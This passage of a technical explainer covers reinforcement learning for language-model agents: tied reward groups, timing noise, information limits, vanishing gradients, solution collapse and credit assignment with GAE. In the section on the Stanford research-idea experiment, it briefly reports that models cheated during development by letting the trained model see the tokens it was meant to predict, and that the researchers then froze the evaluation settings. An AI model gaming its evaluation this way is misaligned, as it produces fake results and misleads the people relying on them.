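These figures assume that every task is equally hard. When tasks differ, ties are more common than the average success rate suggests. If half the tasks have p = 0.19 and half have p = 0.01, the average is 0.1, but 44% of groups contain no success instead of 19%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that mixed difficulty can only raise the rate of ties. They also tested a 9-billion-weight model on school mathematics questions. At the start, it never solved 57.5% of the questions and always solved 22.5%. In a training run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups were tied, mostly because every answer was wrong.

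Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, found that in runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, more than 35% of questions had no correct answer in the group of attempts. Across training checkpoints, the method with more of these questions also had lower test scores (correlation −0.86). Some of that correlation must come from weaker models failing more questions.

### Differences smaller than the noise

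Raw scores almost never tie, because timings are rarely identical. This is also a problem near a local optimum. Suppose all 16 attempts leave the true runtime at 2,000 microseconds, and each timing varies by about 1%, or 20 microseconds. The differences between rewards are then pure noise, but dividing by their standard deviation scales them up to the usual size of an advantage. On average, the luckiest attempt gets an advantage of about 1.8, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever that attempt did.

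*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers the extreme case in which seven rewards in a group of eight are equal and one is slightly higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, exactly as if one attempt had succeeded and seven had failed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 produce nearly the same advantages as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. According to *RAGEN-2* (2026), the variance of the gradient noise is inversely proportional to the variance of the group's rewards, so it quadruples if improvements halve in size while the timer stays the same.

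One remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, this made training faster and raised the peak reward on open-ended writing tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) also found that it helped when rewards were finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when they were sparse and exact. The drawback is that a true gain of a few microseconds produces a very small update. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* analyses a compromise, dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch of tasks, so that each group is weighted in proportion to how much its rewards vary.

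Ranking the attempts removes the scale of their scores as well. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) compared a rank-based reward with the raw score on 12 optimization problems from programming contests. On eight of them, the rank-based reward led to a better best solution or reached it earlier. This is weak evidence, because if the two rewards were equally good, the rank-based one would still win at least eight problems about one time in five. Ranking also doesn't separate programs that are faster from programs that ran faster by chance.

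Timing noise also affects pass-or-fail rewards. If the 2,000-microsecond baseline is an accurate average, about half of the attempts that change nothing will appear to beat it. If it came from an unusually fast run, some real improvements will appear to fail. A required margin, such as the 5% in *CUDA Agent*, guards against false successes but also discards real improvements smaller than that.

The remaining option is to measure more carefully. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports large variation between timings of identical code. It therefore gave each evaluation its own GPU, ran each candidate for 30 minutes, and re-checked suspiciously large speed-ups on a different GPU. At that rate, timing a group of 16 candidates takes eight GPU-hours. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs, so if one timing varies by 20 microseconds, bringing the error down to 1 microsecond takes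 400 runs. Detecting gains half as large takes four times as many runs.

### What developers do with tied groups

One common response is to discard tied groups and sample more tasks until the batch is full, as in DAPO, a widely used 2025 variant of GRPO. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) treat DAPO as the reference method in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. The method restores the size of the update, but the discarded attempts take as much compute as the others. If a share q of groups ends in a tie, filling the batch takes 1/(1 − q) times as many attempts. This is about 1.5 times at the 35% that Zhang and colleagues measured, 6.7 times at p = 0.01 and 63 times at p = 0.001. In the measurements that Gholipour and colleagues collected, generating attempts already takes between 70% and over 90% of training time.

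Discarding also changes what the agent trains on. Tasks it solves about half the time come to dominate the training data, and the hardest tasks, where improvements are rarest, drop out. An agent with only one program to speed up can't switch to another task, so resampling means trying the same program again until an attempt improves it.

Some methods try to avoid generating useless groups by predicting a task's success rate from its history or from a few trial attempts. Gholipour and colleagues list three, which need 2.3 times fewer attempts, up to 3.35 times fewer, and 83% fewer than discarding does. Another method replaces tied groups with informative ones from earlier in training. It needs about 30% as many new attempts, but it must correct for changes in the policy since then. The survey found no test of such filtering on multi-turn tasks with partial credit, and the predictions become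 outdated as the policy learns.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that keeps trying the questions the model has failed. After eight failures, it adds two attempts at a time until one succeeds or it reaches a limit. If all attempts at a question still have the same result, the method replaces the group mean with an estimate that can never be exactly 0 or 1. After 16 failures, the estimate is 1/18, so each failure gets a small negative advantage. The method cut total computation by about 48% with no loss of accuracy, mostly because it updates the model on an average of 4.6 attempts per question instead of 16. The saving would probably be smaller for agents, whose attempts are long and take a lot of computation to generate. If each attempt has a 0.01 chance of success, the first success still takes 100 attempts on average.

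Nie and colleagues kept the tied groups but changed the baseline, giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the other results in the group. With groups of four, this rule raised accuracy from 25.5% to an average of 73.8% over seven runs, while GRPO reached 28.4%. With groups of eight, GRPO reached 81.7% and the fixed rule 85.8%, so the small group size caused much of GRPO's original failure.

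There is a reason to doubt that the fixed rule would rescue a search at p = 0.001. On average, its update points towards more successes, but the size of that average is proportional to p:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \mid \tau \text{ succeeds}\right]$$

Each failed attempt lowers the probability of all its tokens at full strength, whether they were good or bad. When fewer attempts improve, the useful part of the update shrinks, but the noise does not.

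In *HPO*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026) derive the ratio of attempts with negative advantages to attempts with positive ones in groups with at least one success. For groups of 16, it is about 7 to 1 at a success rate of 0.1 and 14 to 1 at 0.01. They tested giving failures less weight when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to diagnose faults in mobile networks. Ignoring failures altogether gave a final reward of 0.71, and the answers shrank to an average of 16 tokens. Full weight gave 0.72, and a weight of 0.6 gave 0.83. A version that adjusts the weight during training reached 0.84, against 0.73 for GRPO. On an arithmetic puzzle, the same model gained almost nothing in the hardest setting, where successes were rarest, and after 200 steps the method was slightly behind GRPO, at 0.17 against 0.19. The method also does nothing for a group in which every attempt fails.

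### How many bits an attempt carries

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail reward answers one such question, so it carries at most 1 bit per attempt. It carries less when the answer is predictable:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If an attempt improves with probability p, learning whether it improved gives an average of 1 bit of information at p = 0.5, 0.47 at p = 0.1, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.011 at p = 0.001. Most of the information at p = 0.001 comes from the rare successes, because each success gives about 10 bits and each failure gives about a thousandth of a bit.

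The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses this ceiling to argue that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to train language models. It compares reinforcement learning with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Ord estimates that each token of that text supplies up to 16 bits at first and about 3 bits for most of the training. A long reasoning attempt takes over 10,000 tokens, and an agent's attempt perhaps a million, but either supplies at most 1 bit. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies between a thousand and a million times less information per unit of computation. In the running example, p = 0.01 and 80,000 tokens per attempt give about a millionth of a bit per token, or 3 million times less than pre-training.

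As successful attempts become rarer, a model gains more information from being shown one and less, on average, from finding out whether its own attempt passed. If an attempt succeeds with probability 0.001, being shown a successful one provides about 10 bits, while a pass/fail result provides 0.011 bits on average. The advantage disappears if the model has to find the successful attempt itself, because it needs about a thousand attempts to gain those 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per attempt.

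The ceiling is mathematically correct, but it limits only how much information the outcomes can provide and doesn't determine how many bits a task requires. Most of what a model learns by predicting text is irrelevant to making a program faster, while the single bit from the timing script is entirely about that goal. Ord acknowledges that information varies in value and gives the exact wording of a hastily written comment as an example of low-value information.

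In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, training with the fixed rule nearly tripled accuracy using little feedback. If the 800 groups they logged in one run are typical of all their runs, each run used 3,200 attempts and therefore received at most 3,200 bits. But the model could already solve many of these questions some of the time, and training mostly made it more reliable. When they sampled many answers per question, training raised the chance of a correct first answer by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of at least one correct answer among a hundred answers by only 2.2.

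Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested what happens when that ability is missing. They used a pass-or-fail reward to train several models to produce a specific film quotation. A model that started with a 3.5% chance of producing it ended at 99.9%. Models that started at 0.5% and 0.3% ended at 10% and 0.7%, and those that started at zero stayed there. This supports the information argument when p is very low, as it is in a search near a local optimum.

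Learning slows down because p falls. Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.001, the information in each attempt drops about 40-fold, while the compute per attempt stays the same. Ord's comparison with pre-training does not by itself explain the slowdown, because a method that was a million times less efficient throughout would need more compute at every stage without slowing down.

The 1-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail rewards, and other rewards can carry more information. Clay and colleagues rewarded the 0.5% model for how closely its output matched the quotation, letter by letter, and it reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem that a model initially solved 3.9% of the time, training with a pass-or-fail reward raised the success rate to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. They could build this reward because they already had the solution to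 the problem, and no such list of intermediate results exists for a program that nobody has yet made faster. Partial credit also failed for a model that they had first trained to avoid the correct answer.

Extra decimal places in a score do not guarantee extra information. Ord notes that a 32-bit number can carry at most 32 bits but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. If true runtimes in a group vary as much as the timer's error, and both follow a normal distribution, one timing carries half a bit about the true runtime. If the true runtimes vary only a tenth as much as the error, one timing carries 0.007 bits, less than an exact pass-or-fail reward at p = 0.001. A graded reward therefore helps most when attempts still differ substantially.

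Written feedback can carry more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written feedback can carry up to about 17,600 bits, though predictable prose carries far less. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts from which GRPO learns nothing. Their transcripts show that five attempts reached the length limit, four of them without running any code, and that the other three ran code based on the same kind of mistake. The paper's method gives a teacher model information from such failures and trains the policy to imitate the teacher.

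## Why can a policy stop improving when better solutions exist?

Learning can slow because few attempts would improve the program, but a policy can also stall when a much better approach is available and would often succeed if tried. Policy-gradient training samples an action only as often as the policy takes it, so a policy that nearly always chooses the same approach learns very slowly about others.

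### The push towards a rare action

Suppose the agent from the running example makes one choice at the start of each attempt. It either makes small edits, which earn an average reward of 0.1, or rewrites the algorithm, which earns an average of 0.5 because half of the policy's rewrites work. Rewriting a little more often always raises the policy's average reward, so the policy is not at a local optimum.

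A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. With two actions and a single weight θ, the probability of rewriting is π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The average reward is 0.1 + 0.4π, and its gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.4\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

The 0.4 is how much more a rewrite earns than tinkering. The factor 1 − π shrinks harmlessly as the policy learns to choose the better action. The factor π is the problem, because it is close to zero when the policy hardly ever rewrites. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive the same result for any number of actions and situations. The push on an action in a given situation is proportional to the product of the action's probability, its advantage, and how often the policy reaches that situation.

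The next table assumes a step size of 1 and, except in the last column, an exactly known gradient.

| Probability of rewriting | Gradient | Updates to reach 50% | Groups of 16 with at least one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 33 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 270 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.00040 | 2,530 | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.000040 | 25,000 | 0.16% |

Each time the probability of a rewrite falls tenfold, recovery takes roughly ten times as long. A real learner must also estimate the gradient from its attempts, which adds a lot of noise. When none of the 16 attempts is a rewrite, they all made the same choice and their advantages sum to zero, so their updates to the probability of that choice cancel. At a probability of 0.0001, the policy makes one rewrite per 10,000 attempts on average, or one per 800 million tokens.

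Imitation, which trains the policy to copy a successful rewrite, works much faster. Its gradient with respect to θ is 1 − π, which is largest when the policy almost never rewrites. Starting from a rewrite probability of 0.0001, the policy reaches 0.5 in about ten updates.

The same shrinkage affects every step of a long attempt. In *Harnessing Uncertainty*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that the average squared push on the model's scores is 1 minus the sum of the squared action probabilities. With two actions, that is 0.5 when the policy is undecided and 0.02 when it is 99% sure. They consider this a defect because the policy learns too slowly from correct, confident steps, so they enlarge the updates there. This would not help the agent above, because the pushes in a group without rewrites cancel at any scale.

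### When many choices must go right

Agarwal and colleagues also constructed an environment in which the gradient practically disappears. Its H + 2 states form a chain, and only the last state gives a reward. At each intermediate state, one of four actions moves the agent one state closer to the end and the other three move it back. If the policy picks the forward action less than a quarter of the time, the agent drifts backwards, and each additional state cuts its chance of reaching the end to about a third of what it was.

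For long chains, the gradient of such a policy is provably at most (1/3)^(H/4), while its total reward falls short of the best by about (H + 1)/8 or more. With H = 1,000, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but the policy earns at least 125 less than the best policy, and no policy can earn more than 1,001. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a computer using it would round this gradient to zero. The second derivatives are just as small, so methods that use curvature don't help either.

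A gradient near zero can mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it never gets near the reward.

The chain is much harder than optimizing a program because a wrong turn in the chain undoes earlier progress, and the policy starts out no better than random, whereas a language model starts with considerable skill. In a milder case, an agent must get all 40 turns right, and the outcome of each turn is independent of the others. An agent that gets each turn right 90% of the time succeeds in 1.5% of attempts. At 80% it succeeds about once in 7,500 attempts, and at 50% about once in a trillion. A modest difference in skill per turn can therefore determine whether the agent ever receives a reward to learn from.

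Agarwal and colleagues also showed that a softmax policy eventually becomes optimal if training starts from every state with some probability and the exact gradient is known. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can take extremely long. Its example is another chain-like environment, with at most three actions per state and a policy that starts with equal probability on every action. The number of updates needed to learn each key state is at least roughly the number needed for the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. At that rate, if the first key state takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

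Both environments are worst cases designed to make the plain gradient fail, and other methods can handle them. Natural policy gradient corrects for how little the probabilities respond to the weights near certainty, and the number of updates it needs grows only polynomially with the horizon. In the two-action example, it removes the factor π(1 − π) and takes about 23 updates from a starting probability of 0.0001. But computing its updates requires knowing how much better rewriting is, which the policy can learn only by rewriting. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states can also solve the chain in a reasonable number of attempts.

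### Skills that compete for the same weights

A language model uses the same weights for tinkering and rewriting, so practice at one can make it worse at the other. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed this in a problem with two situations and two actions, where each situation has a different correct action. J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of choosing correctly in each. One of the weights favours the first action over the second in both situations, so the two skills pull it in opposite directions. Writing x for J(1 − J), the skills change at these rates:

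$$\dot J_1 = 2x_1^2 - x_1x_2 \qquad \dot J_2 = 2x_2^2 - x_1x_2$$

Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time on one skill and 10% of the time on another. The first skill then improves at a rate of 0.10, while the second gets worse at a rate of 0.006. The second can't start to recover until the first passes about 76%. By then the second has declined further, and it recovers slowly because its rate of improvement depends on the square of its success rate. When the first skill is at 99% and the second at 1%, total reward rises about 640 times more slowly than when both are at 50%. On a learning curve this looks like a plateau, although the policy has mastered only half of the problem.

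In simulations that started from poor performance, 20% of runs crossed an extremely flat plateau. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the last. The plateaus disappeared when each skill had its own network, when the training data came from random actions, or when the policy learned by imitation. Under imitation, the push on each skill is proportional to 1 − J instead of J(1 − J), where J is performance on that skill, so the weakest skill receives the strongest push. Mixing 10% random actions into the policy's own behaviour also keeps the push above zero for a skill the policy completely lacks.

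These problems involve one choice per attempt, and Schaul and colleagues only hypothesized that the same mechanism causes plateaus in video games. They noted that many complex tasks show no plateaus, perhaps because learning one skill often helps with others. Whether a language model gets worse at rewriting as it gets better at tinkering is a separate empirical question. An average over many runs would hide the effect, so a developer would have to track each skill separately within one run.

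### Attempts that grow alike

The usual warning sign in language-model training is a fall in entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. It is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Entropy falls as training reinforces outputs that scored well, so the policy samples them more often and they are reinforced again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring.

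Entropy measures the spread of tokens, though, and two attempts can use different words to express the same solution. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured the diversity of solutions. They built problems with many correct answers, including graph colouring, arithmetic puzzles and Python programs, and a checker that determines whether an answer is correct and which solution it is. Their diversity score is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions.

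Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three training rules on five kinds of problem, and the diversity of its solutions fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 unseen Python problems in more than one way. After training with a variant of GRPO, it did so for as few as 22. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, found only one to four solutions in 512 attempts at each Python problem, although the problems have several hundred on average. The researchers had no earlier version of that model to compare it with, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the narrow range of solutions.

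Training can narrow a policy to one solution even when the checker gives every correct answer the same reward, because a solution with a small early lead appears in more attempts and so receives more reinforcement. As another solution's probability approaches zero, so does its expected gradient, as in the table of rewriting probabilities. Once the attempts in a group are nearly identical, their rewards are too, which leaves the training rule almost no differences in reward to learn from.

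To counter this, d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each solution the model finds and regularly train the model to imitate all of them equally, so the policy doesn't have to rediscover a rare solution to keep learning from it. In tests with models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this raised accuracy and diversity. However, the method can only preserve solutions the model has found at least once, and the tests used short answers rather than long agent attempts.

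Researchers disagree about how much falling entropy matters. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that early entropy collapse generally went with worse test results, and that a stronger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probabilities spread out, improved those results in two preliminary runs. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) keeps entropy on a chosen curve by rejecting some samples, and reports steadier gains than earlier methods. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without any loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two varies greatly across tasks. Entropy is therefore an unreliable sign of whether a policy can still improve.

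### Training a model to propose research ideas

The most relevant experiment for an agent that improves something measurable is in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), from Stanford. Si, Yang and colleagues asked language models for ideas to improve two training programs and ran each idea to test it. The first program, adapted from the nanoGPT speedrun, trains a small language model for a fixed 25 minutes, and the reward is one divided by the model's final error. The second uses GRPO to teach mathematics to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the reward is the accuracy it reaches within a fixed time.

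They built an automated system, which they call the executor, to turn ideas into experiments:

1. A language model writes ten versions of the code change for an idea in parallel. If a version doesn't fit the existing code, the model gets up to two chances to correct it, and the system keeps the first version that fits.
2. A scheduler checks what computing resources the experiment needs and waits for free GPUs.
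3. A worker runs the experiment and uploads the results. If the code crashes, the idea scores 0.

During development, models cheated by making several changes that let the small language model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues then froze the evaluation settings and required the model to predict one token at a time in the final test.

The first method was evolutionary search, which leaves the proposing model's weights unchanged. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed 50 or 80 ideas. Some combined earlier successful ideas, and others had to differ from what it had already tried. Combinations made up half of the ideas at first and a larger share as the search went on.

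| Task | Starting program | Best found by search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| nanoGPT, time to reach the target | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human mathematics result came from a Stanford class that was assigned the same task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found its 69.4% solution in the second round by simplifying GRPO and tuning its settings. The search picked the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation questions, so some or all of the 0.6-point lead over the best student may be luck. On nanoGPT, Claude Opus 4.5 combined several changes and was still improving in the ninth round, whereas Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early. The search was still far from the human record, to which dozens of people had contributed.

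Si and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model that proposed the ideas, Qwen3-30B, an open model. Each task had one fixed prompt, with groups of 256 ideas for the mathematics program and 128 for nanoGPT. Running a full group of nanoGPT ideas at once took 1,024 GPUs. Average accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, and average reward on nanoGPT rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best result in each round fluctuated with no clear upward trend on either task.

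The final average scores were still below those of the unmodified programs, which scored 0.480 on mathematics and about 0.307 on nanoGPT. Because a crash scores 0, fewer crashes could account for the whole improvement. The reported averages would result if every idea that ran only matched the starting program, and the share that ran rose from 53% to 71% on mathematics and from 63% to 80% on nanoGPT. As with the raw-score reward in the running example, the training may mainly have taught the model to avoid changes that break the program.

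The model's behaviour supports this explanation. In the first nanoGPT round, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes: swapping one method of rescaling the network's internal numbers for another, or averaging the weights saved during training. Averaging was sensible, since Opus's best solution also used it, but by the end these two changes made up 119 of the 128 ideas, leaving only nine per round for everything else.

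The model's written reasoning also became much shorter, while its ideas stayed about the same length. During the first 20 rounds, the 30% of ideas with the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than the 30% with the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which the executor often failed to implement. If so, the reward penalized complicated ideas partly because of the executor's limits.

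The experiment does not show that evolutionary search is better than reinforcement learning. The search used stronger models and showed them earlier results, whereas Qwen saw only the original program. The reinforcement-learning runs tested far more ideas, roughly 10,000 on mathematics against 500 for each search, and 8,700 on nanoGPT against 800. No run had an untrained Qwen propose the same number of ideas, so it is unclear whether training lowered the chance of an exceptional idea or just failed to raise it. GRPO maximizes the average reward, so a policy that reliably earns a modest score can beat one that usually fails but occasionally makes a discovery. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* changes that objective to favour the best attempts.

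Si and colleagues tried three fixes on the mathematics task and stopped each one early:

- Showing the model earlier ideas and their results made no significant difference.
- Rewarding longer output kept the reasoning from shrinking, but the total reward did not rise.
- Penalizing ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round kept the wording varied, but results were not markedly better.

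### Later evidence and fixes

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats the Stanford results with the same numbers, so it is not a replication. In the closest independent test, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026, *REI*) trained models to propose software improvements, using past code changes as examples and a learned model to score new ideas. They sorted each idea into a family of methods. During training with GRPO, measures of wording changed by only 2–8%, while measures of method variety fell by 18–29%. This may explain why the Stanford word-overlap penalty did so little, since a model can reword the same method indefinitely.

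More accurate scoring made the concentration worse. As the scoring model's accuracy at ranking pairs of ideas rose from 55% to 67% and then 83%, the share of ideas from the most common family rose from 49% to 59% and then 63%. Zou and colleagues found that the best of eight ideas improved on the training task, which did not happen in the Stanford experiment, but most of the improvement disappeared on other tasks.

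The proposed remedy labels each idea with its family and lowers the reward for ideas from families that usually score well, except for the best idea from each family in the group. On a test based on nanoGPT speedrun records, this cut the most common family's share from 62% under GRPO to 34%, while an ordinary entropy bonus left it at 64%. The model's top-ranked idea belonged to the right family in 43% of cases, up from 22%, but that is an increase from 5 to 10 cases out of only 23.

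In a simulated 30-round search, the method also gained 25% more than GRPO. However, the simulation returned each family's past gains from largest to smallest, which favours any method that spreads its ideas across families. The effect was smaller in a real recommendation system, where a coding agent implemented each idea and a training run tested it. There, the chance that at least one of the top three ideas helped rose from 79% to 83%.

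Freezing the model's weights doesn't fully prevent this narrowing. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran research loops in which a frozen language model repeatedly edited a training program and kept the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds, the edits kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50–70%. By round 300, gains on the score the loop optimized were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests. Si and colleagues did not check whether their best ideas worked on other data or at larger scale, so their search results may be similarly inflated.

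He and colleagues reduced the narrowing by 69% with three changes to the loop. The modified loop favoured neglected kinds of edit, rejected ideas too similar to recent ones, and returned to an earlier version when results on a separate test fell too far behind. It improved its own score about as fast as the original or slightly more slowly, but a much larger share of its gains carried over to tests that no part of the loop had seen.

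## How is one final reward spread over a long sequence of actions?

When an attempt beats the current best, the learning algorithm must divide a single reward among all the agent's actions. Most of the standard methods for doing this are more than 30 years old, and developers of language models still choose among them, based largely on how much they trust a critic's predictions.

Suppose the agent from the running example takes only five turns and gets the program to run in under 2,000 microseconds, so the pass-or-fail reward is 1. Before each turn, a critic estimates the probability of success.

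| Turn | What the agent does | Critic's prediction before the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the code | 0.10 |
| 2 | Profiles the program and finds the bottleneck | 0.10 |
| 3 | Rewrites the slow loop but introduces a bug | 0.60 |
| 4 | Fixes the bug and speeds up the loop | 0.55 |
| 5 | Runs the tests and stops | 0.90 |

### The same credit for every action

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, scales the update for every action in an attempt by the same number, the final reward minus a baseline. With a final reward of 1 and a baseline of 0.10, that number is 0.9 for each of the five turns, including the one that introduced the bug. GRPO does the same, using the group's mean reward as the baseline.

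This rule assumes nothing about which turns matter, and its mistakes cancel out over many attempts. If reading a certain file has no effect on success, the pushes towards it in successful attempts balance the pushes away from it in failed ones. The estimate is therefore unbiased (right on average). Its weakness is variance, the scatter of individual estimates around the average.

Suppose a check raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, and the agent makes it in half of its attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, the difference in success rate between those with and without the check has a standard error of 25 percentage points, so a gain of 10 points can't be reliably distinguished from noise. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 400 attempts.

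The gradient gets noisier as attempts get longer, because each additional action receives the same noisy signal. Zhang calculates that the variance of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of turns, and concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio is about 100 times worse at 100 turns than at one. The variance does grow 100-fold, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold. Zhang also recounts experiments in which agents trained with equal credit settled into repetitive behaviour, because the signal was too noisy to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

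### Discounting

Discounting multiplies a reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for each action that comes after the one being credited. With γ = 0.9, the five turns get 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 before any baseline. The final test run gets the most credit, and finding the bottleneck gets less than introducing the bug.

The rule assumes that an action's influence fades with time. This is reasonable for a robot keeping its balance, but a poor fit for an agent whose success depends on something it found out early.

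Discounting also changes the goal. With γ = 0.99 per turn, a 10-turn approach that succeeds half the time is worth 0.46 at the start, while a 40-turn approach that succeeds 60% of the time is worth 0.41. Training would favour the worse approach however many attempts it used, so the error is a bias. If γ is 0.99 per token instead, a reward 80,000 tokens away shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁴⁹. Developers of language models therefore usually set γ to 1, as ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) notes, and the rest of this section does the same.

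### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, gives each action credit for how much it changed the critic's prediction. The credit is called the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction before action t, and r_t is any reward that arrives directly after the action. When the only reward comes at the end, δ is the change in the prediction, except for the last action, where it is the final reward minus the last prediction. The five turns get 0, 0.50, −0.05, 0.35 and 0.10. Finding the bottleneck now gets the most credit, and the bug gets slightly negative credit.

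These credits add up to 0.9, the same amount that equal credit gave to each turn, because every intermediate prediction is added once and subtracted once.

One-step credit is accurate only if the critic's predictions are. Suppose the critic can't interpret the profiler's output and still predicts 0.10 after turn 2. Turn 2 then gets no credit, and turn 3, which introduced the bug, gets 0.45. The credits still add up to 0.9, so the total doesn't reveal the error. The same error recurs in every similar attempt, so more data for the policy doesn't average it out.

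If the critic is accurate, one-step credit has very little noise, because nothing that happens after turn 3 can affect the credit for turn 3. Some noise remains when the action is a whole turn, because the turn's credit also depends on the environment's response. For example, a test that fails at random would lower the credit for a good edit.

The critic can learn from the same errors by moving each prediction towards the one that follows it. This is called bootstrapping, because the critic learns partly from its own predictions. It can take many successes to change the early predictions. If the critic stores a separate prediction for each state and updates each one once as the attempt unfolds, the first success changes only the prediction before turn 5. The second also reaches the one before turn 4, and the fifth reaches the one before turn 1. A neural network speeds this up by sharing what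 it learns between similar states, but attempts also run to thousands of tokens instead of five turns.

### Eligibility traces and generalized advantage estimation

Eligibility traces let one temporal-difference error affect many earlier actions at once. The algorithm gives each action a trace of 1, then multiplies it by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, with every later action. When an error occurs, the algorithm credits every action so far in proportion to its trace.

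With λ = 0.5, the jump of 0.50 at turn 2 adds 0.50 to turn 2 and 0.25 to turn 1. The drop of 0.05 at turn 3 then subtracts 0.05 from turn 3, 0.025 from turn 2 and 0.0125 from turn 1. After the remaining two turns are included, the totals for turns 1 to 5 are 0.29, 0.58, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.10.

Generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, reaches the same totals by looking forwards from each action:

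$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

PPO normally calculates its advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds an action's full temporal-difference error to the next one multiplied by λ, the one after that multiplied by λ², and so on.

| Turn | Equal credit | GAE, λ = 0 (one-step) | GAE, λ = 0.5 | GAE, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the code | 0.90 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.90 |
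| 2. Finds the bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 3. Introduces a bug | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 4. Fixes it and speeds up the loop | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5. Runs the tests | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At λ = 1, the errors from action t onwards add up to the final reward minus the critic's prediction before that action. This resembles equal credit, except that the baseline changes as the attempt goes on. The result is unbiased even with a bad critic, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen.

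Credit at λ = 1 is also noisy. The turn that introduced the bug gets +0.40 because the agent later recovered. If the critic is right that 55% of attempts recover from this point, the other 45% fail and give the same turn −0.60. The average is 0.55 × 0.40 − 0.45 × 0.60 = −0.05, which is exactly the one-step credit. *TPPO* (2026) makes the general point that, at λ = 1, a token's credit equals on average the true change in the chance of success. Lowering λ reduces the noise, but it also adds the critic's errors if the critic is imperfect.

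### Setting λ for thousands of tokens

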